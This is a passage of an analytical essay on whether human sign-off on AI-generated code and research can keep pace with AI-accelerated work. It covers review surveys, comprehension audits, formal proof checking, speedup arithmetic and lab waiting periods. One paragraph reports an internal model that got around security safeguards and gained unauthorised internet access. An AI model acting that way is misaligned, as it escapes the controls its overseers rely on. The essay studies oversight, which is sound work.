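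In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47 percent does not mean that people have left the process. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent (47 + 82 − 100) work in organisations that do both. An agent's review of its own code adds less than an independent review, because the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

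The survey suggests that many manual reviews are shallow. Only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Twenty-two percent said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most organisations have little idea what share of defects their reviewers catch.

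LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and only 14 percent chose the person who approved it. By contrast, an engineer who seals a building plan cannot pass responsibility to the client. If approvers expect little blame, they have less reason to read carefully, though they are also less likely to become moral crumple zones.

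CodeRabbit has already dropped human review for most of its own low-risk changes. It tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the right to skip it until their record improves. Whether review is required therefore depends on results, as in Utah's prescription pilot, but CodeRabbit can reinstate the requirement for one engineer without changing the rule for everyone.

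Other companies are adding approvals. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages. A single interview cannot show how common this is, but as with the American two-person crew rule, the mandate came after the automation.

### Testing whether the signer understands

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is "meaningless", and propose that AI laboratories test comprehension directly. Their "comprehension audit" resembles an oral examination:

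1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or development work, such as a change to how the laboratory trains its models.
2. The people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. Together, they must understand its design, its code and the process that produced it in depth, and be familiar with its main findings. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.
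3. If they fail, they stop developing the work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the gap.
4. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and has to withdraw the affected releases.

This is a form of sampled review in which auditors examine the signers instead of the outputs. The work required depends on the number of audits, not the amount of code, which is a great advantage when output per engineer has grown 45-fold. Auditing signers would also give a laboratory a way to enforce a rule like North Carolina's, which requires engineers to be able to reproduce an AI program's output.

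The audits would go against how people now work with AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much faster on average. People who depend on agents may therefore be least able to explain what the agents wrote.

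A team that passes an audit has shown only that it understands one piece of work, and it may not have read the rest. Understanding a design also does not guarantee that every error in it has been found. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published regime for advanced AI that makes passing such an audit a condition of continuing the work, and a laboratory that adopted one alone would risk pausing while its competitors carried on.

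### Papers that authors must explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a milder test. For its 2026 edition, authors could opt in to a one-time automated review. The conference then changed its submission rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

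The video rule allows for the possibility that a machine did most of the work, but requires a person to explain it. Enforcing the rule takes little effort, because a specialist can often tell from a short talk whether the speaker knows which step is difficult. But an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and an author on video cannot be questioned, unlike the researchers in a comprehension audit. The video also does not establish that the result is correct. Publishing the submissions helps with that because rival researchers can look for mistakes, as opposing lawyers look for invented citations.

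Submissions have risen despite the new limits. The two previous editions of STOC drew about 800 each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get about half as much of their time.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits how many papers an author can submit but doesn't test whether the author understands them. For 2027 the limit is 20 papers per author, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. A researcher with 20 papers at one conference can hardly have directed each of them closely enough to meet an engineering board's standard of responsible charge. The rule therefore reduces the number of papers sent to reviewers but does little to make established authors more careful about what they sign.

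### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a stronger substitute for a referee's line-by-line reading. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. People or AI systems write the definitions and the statement of the theorem, then a proof. The kernel accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly that statement. The check is equally strict however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

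The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows why this matters. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 after finding it with Claude. It was 17 million lines long. At ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, a referee would need

17,000,000 / (10 × 60 × 8) = about 3,500 days,

or 14 years of work. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week, which a referee could read in about 16 days at the same pace.

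Machine checking can also find errors that human referees missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean will accept a proof that every prime number between 24 and 28 is a perfect square, because there are no primes between 24 and 28. A theorem that looks important can be empty in the same way if a carelessly written condition is one that nothing satisfies. Lean also defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula that looks familiar may state something different. Lean can list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a proof relies on, but readers need to check that they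 are all standard.

This leaves the signer much less to check. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines of Lean, although a careful reader must also check the definitions behind them. Mathematicians had written those definitions and used them to prove other theorems before the proof existed, so a hidden mistake is less likely. A theory that an AI system has just invented, with its own definitions, would need much closer reading.

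A referee also judges whether a result is interesting and well explained, which the kernel cannot do. A correct proof that nobody understands may settle a question, but it gives other mathematicians few ideas to use. STOC's video rule addresses this gap, since an author can have a valid proof and be unable to explain it.

The same method can work for software when people can state exactly what a program should do. Engineers have proved that some compilers, which translate code into a form computers can run, and parts of some encryption software are correct. With such a proof, a person would approve the specification instead of the code. But most code has no complete specification, and ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

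Much of AI research is even harder to check this way. A claim that a new training method produces a better model depends on which data the researchers used, what they measured and whether the improvement would recur in a larger model. Someone still has to decide whether the experiment supports the claim, even if a computer can verify the arithmetic.

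## How much a remaining sign-off would slow AI research

Suppose an AI research project used to take 100 days, and people spent five of those days checking and approving the work. If AI makes the rest of the work 100 times faster, those 95 days shrink to about one. The checking and approval still take five days, so the whole project takes about six days, about 17 times faster than before.

Amdahl's law is the general formula for this. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors: the part of a process that does not get faster limits the speedup of the whole. If s is the share of the original time that people spend on sign-off and k is the speedup of the rest, then

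overall speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

| Speedup of the rest (k) | Overall speedup if s = 5 percent | Sign-off's share of the new total time | Overall speedup if s = 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 percent | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34 percent | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84 percent | 67 |
| No limit | 20 | 100 percent | 200 |

The last column applies if people review only a tenth of what they used to and machines check the rest. A check that starts at 5 percent of a project's time barely slows the project when AI doubles the pace of the other work, but it takes up most of the project's time when AI speeds that work up a hundredfold. A laboratory therefore has little reason to drop the check today, but would have a strong reason once its AI systems are far more capable.

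### Time spent and time waiting

The formula assumes that all work stops during review, but in practice agents can start the next project while a reviewer examines the last one. The time per project is then the longer of the agents' time and the reviewer's time, instead of their sum. At k = 10, the agents need 9.5 days per project and the reviewer needs five, so review adds no delay. At k = 100, the agents finish in a day but the reviewer still needs five, so overlap raises the speedup only from 17 to 20. If the reviewer rejects something, the agents may also have to redo whatever they built on it. Redoing a small code change takes little work, but repeating a large training run is very expensive.

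A company can also add reviewers. Five people who split the five days of checking could finish in one, which at k = 100 would give

1 / (0.01 + 0.0095) = about 51.

This works for a hundred separate code changes, but less well when one person has to understand the whole project. New reviewers also take time to learn a system.

Waiting can cost more than reading. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, items arrive at random for a single reviewer, the reading times vary, and

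average time to approval = average reading time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy).

An item that takes an hour to read is approved after an average of two hours if the reviewer is busy 50 percent of the time, ten hours at 90 percent, and 100 hours at 99 percent. Reviews also stop when reviewers go home, so an agent that finishes at six on a Friday evening may wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, for a ten-minute review.

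A company that calculates s from its reviewers' timesheets will miss the time projects spend waiting for a reviewer. If the original 100 days included five days of reading and 15 days of waiting, sign-off took 20 percent of the time, and no improvement in AI could make the project more than five times faster. Waiting is safer to cut than reading, because reviewers who work in shifts or have some slack in their day can shorten the queue without reading any less carefully. But the company has to pay for that slack, whereas it saves money if reviewers skim.

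Human approval may not be the only slow part, because experiments also need computing time. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 days went on experiments that agents cannot hurry, five on sign-off and 75 on everything else. At k = 100:

- with sign-off: 20 + 5 + 0.75 = 25.75 days, a speedup of 3.9;
- without it: 20 + 0.75 = 20.75 days, a speedup of 4.8.

Dropping the check would then make the project about a quarter faster, or about six times faster if agents could also speed up the experiments.

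### A full check, an empty signature or a sample

Other fields have kept a full check, kept a signature without the check, or removed the check in stages. To compare these outcomes, suppose the project consists of 100 code changes and a careful reviewer spends 24 minutes on each, for a total of five eight-hour days. Assume also that ten of the changes contain a fault, that the reviewer catches 60 percent of the faults, which is about the rate in the Swedish ECG study, and that k is 100.

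| What people do | Overall speedup | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every change for 24 minutes | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Sign every change after one minute | 83 | about 0 | 10 |
| Read a random 10 percent | 67 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

A full check makes the project take four times as long as sampling does, and prevents more than half of the faults. Physicians who read ECGs still do something close to a full check, although they correct the software less often than they used to.

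Signing without review, as in the foreclosure affidavits, is nearly as fast as having no human sign-off. However, the table leaves out the time a change waits for the signer. A signer may not get to a change until the next morning, even if signing it takes one minute, so a signature without review can delay the work without making it safer.

Sampling misses almost as many faults as the empty signature, which makes staged removal look pointless. Its protection comes mainly from the conditions for reducing the check. The FDA let AutoPap clear only the slides least likely to contain cancer. Similarly, a laboratory could allow sampling only after the share of faulty changes had fallen below one in 1,000. The project would then contain 0.1 faults on average. Reading every change instead of a tenth of them would catch an extra 0.054 faults per project and take an extra 4.5 days, or

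4.5 / 0.054 = about 83 days of reading per extra fault caught.

The sample can still alert reviewers to a rise in the fault rate. If a new model pushed the rate back up to 10 percent, reviewers would find their first fault after two or three days on average. By then the agents would have merged about 17 faulty changes.

That may be tolerable for bugs in an internal tool, but it would be much less so if one of the 17 had switched off the monitoring of the agents. Because some faults do much more harm than others, a company could read every change to its security and training systems and sample the rest, much as the Illinois bank examined only its larger cheques.

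### What forecasting models assume about people

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

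This is weak evidence about sign-off. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how METR treated human review. Also, at a twofold speedup, a check that takes 5 percent of the time reduces the gain only from 2 to 1.9, a difference too small to detect in estimates this uncertain.

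The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's results to revise its predictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times faster. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times more productive. By Amdahl's law, if half of the research time went on computing that AI did not speed up, the other half would have to go 5.7 times faster to make the whole 1.7 times faster.

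They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition concerns ability, so a company could have such a system and still require people to approve its experiments. But they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which rules out an approval requirement strict enough to slow research substantially.

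*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents another forecast, which explicitly models how researchers divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. A requirement for human accountability would give them more to do. Even without that requirement, it predicts that AI won't outperform top experts at nearly everything until February 2029. Most of the delay comes from the assumption that AI improves slowly at judging whether an experiment's measurements reflect what people want from an AI model. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate for that skill, the date is 20 months earlier, in June 2027.

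In this model, people would keep slowing research mainly because machines could not yet replace their judgement. A mandated sign-off, by contrast, can continue after machines are able to do the job. It could also keep slowing research, because its share of the total time grows as the other steps get faster. But companies can overlap review with other work, hire reviewers, hand part of the checking to other AI systems or let people read less. The argument against a lasting slowdown seems stronger unless the rule also sets a minimum review time or limits the number of items per reviewer.

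### Six weeks before training, two weeks before use

Anthropic has provided a rough test of how much a pause slows research. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

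A commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, though another commenter thought a whistleblower might expose a fake pause.

Anthropic also said that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei described this as an experiment and proposed that lawmakers require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

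In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each pause would delay later milestones.

| Pause | What it would postpone | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14 days before using each new model in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
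| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days before using each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

On these figures, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 6 percent of its length, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the pause and can apply what they learn to the run when it starts.

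The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The estimates assume the company keeps the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer version, Lifland generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A company that applied the rule only to its largest releases would lose less time.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the same model of delay, so their agreement doesn't confirm that it is right, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

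Some critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six such waits would total 84 days.

A waiting period differs from a sign-off because it can pass without anyone examining the model, but the estimates still suggest where a sign-off would slow research most. Requiring approval for a single training run slows research little if other work continues, even when approval takes weeks. Requiring approval before each new model joins the research slows it more, because every later round of improvement is delayed. A thorough examination that took two weeks per model would add no delay beyond the wait Anthropic has already accepted, as long as the examiners worked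 during that wait.

### Where AI research differs from the precedents

AI researchers need no licence, so no board can take one away for careless approval. This suggests that they would check work less carefully than engineers do. It also suggests that a sign-off rule would not last as long, since no licensed profession depends on it for income and fewer people would have a financial motive to defend it once it became useless. Employees can still try to influence the pace of research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Unlike the railway firemen's agreement, their statement does not bind any employer.

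AI research also lacks a long accident record. The 1981 task force could draw on 19 million departures by two-person jets, but nobody has comparable evidence on research with fewer human approvals. The effect of this gap depends on who bears the burden of proof. European regulators kept the second pilot because manufacturers could not show that flying without one was equally safe. In a laboratory, a manager who wants to drop an approval step may not have to show that dropping it is safe, and can point out that nobody has proved the step prevents harm. The lack of evidence therefore makes early removal likely, unless the company puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the check.

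A serious accident could reverse this, as the Lac-Mégantic disaster helped to do for train crews. In a milder example from September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

The speed of change makes evidence go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The 3,000 fault-free checks needed to show that fewer than one code change in 1,000 is faulty would take, at 24 minutes each,

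3,000 × 24 / 60 = 1,200 hours,

or 150 working days for one reviewer. By then the company would probably be using a different model. Ten reviewers could finish in three weeks, but they would have to start again for the next model, or assume that it was at least as reliable as the last. Reviewers also have less time to learn a model's typical mistakes than a physician who uses the same ECG software for years. Rapid change therefore points to weaker checks, and to companies dropping approvals on the strength of results from older models.

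Competition across borders also adds pressure to drop a sign-off. An American railway that paid for firemen did not risk losing its domestic freight to a Chinese railway, but *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The pressure should depend on how much the check delays research. If the AI Futures Project is right, a six-week training delay uses up only two or three days of that lead, so competition is a poor reason to drop an approval that takes an afternoon. It is a better argument against long waits before each model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes competition will instead lead rivals to copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers.

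Laboratories can hide failures that an airline or a builder could not, because a collapsed walkway brings in investigators while a faulty experiment may remain in the company's own files. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, protecting information that could help other developers, is legitimate, but the redactions would also make it hard to notice if the company's human checks had become a formality.

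Companies also judge whether they have reached their own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. With this kind of secrecy, sign-off would probably remain mandatory but become a formality, because few outsiders would find out. Outside evaluators working inside the company could partly correct for this. Anthropic has begun to let some in, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made.

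Because a company can change its own policy, it would probably soon drop any approval that became expensive. It can also add a check much faster than a government could. Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait without needing a law, and could end it just as quickly. The law Amodei proposes would stop the company from dropping the wait, but its managers would still decide how carefully anyone examined the model during that time.
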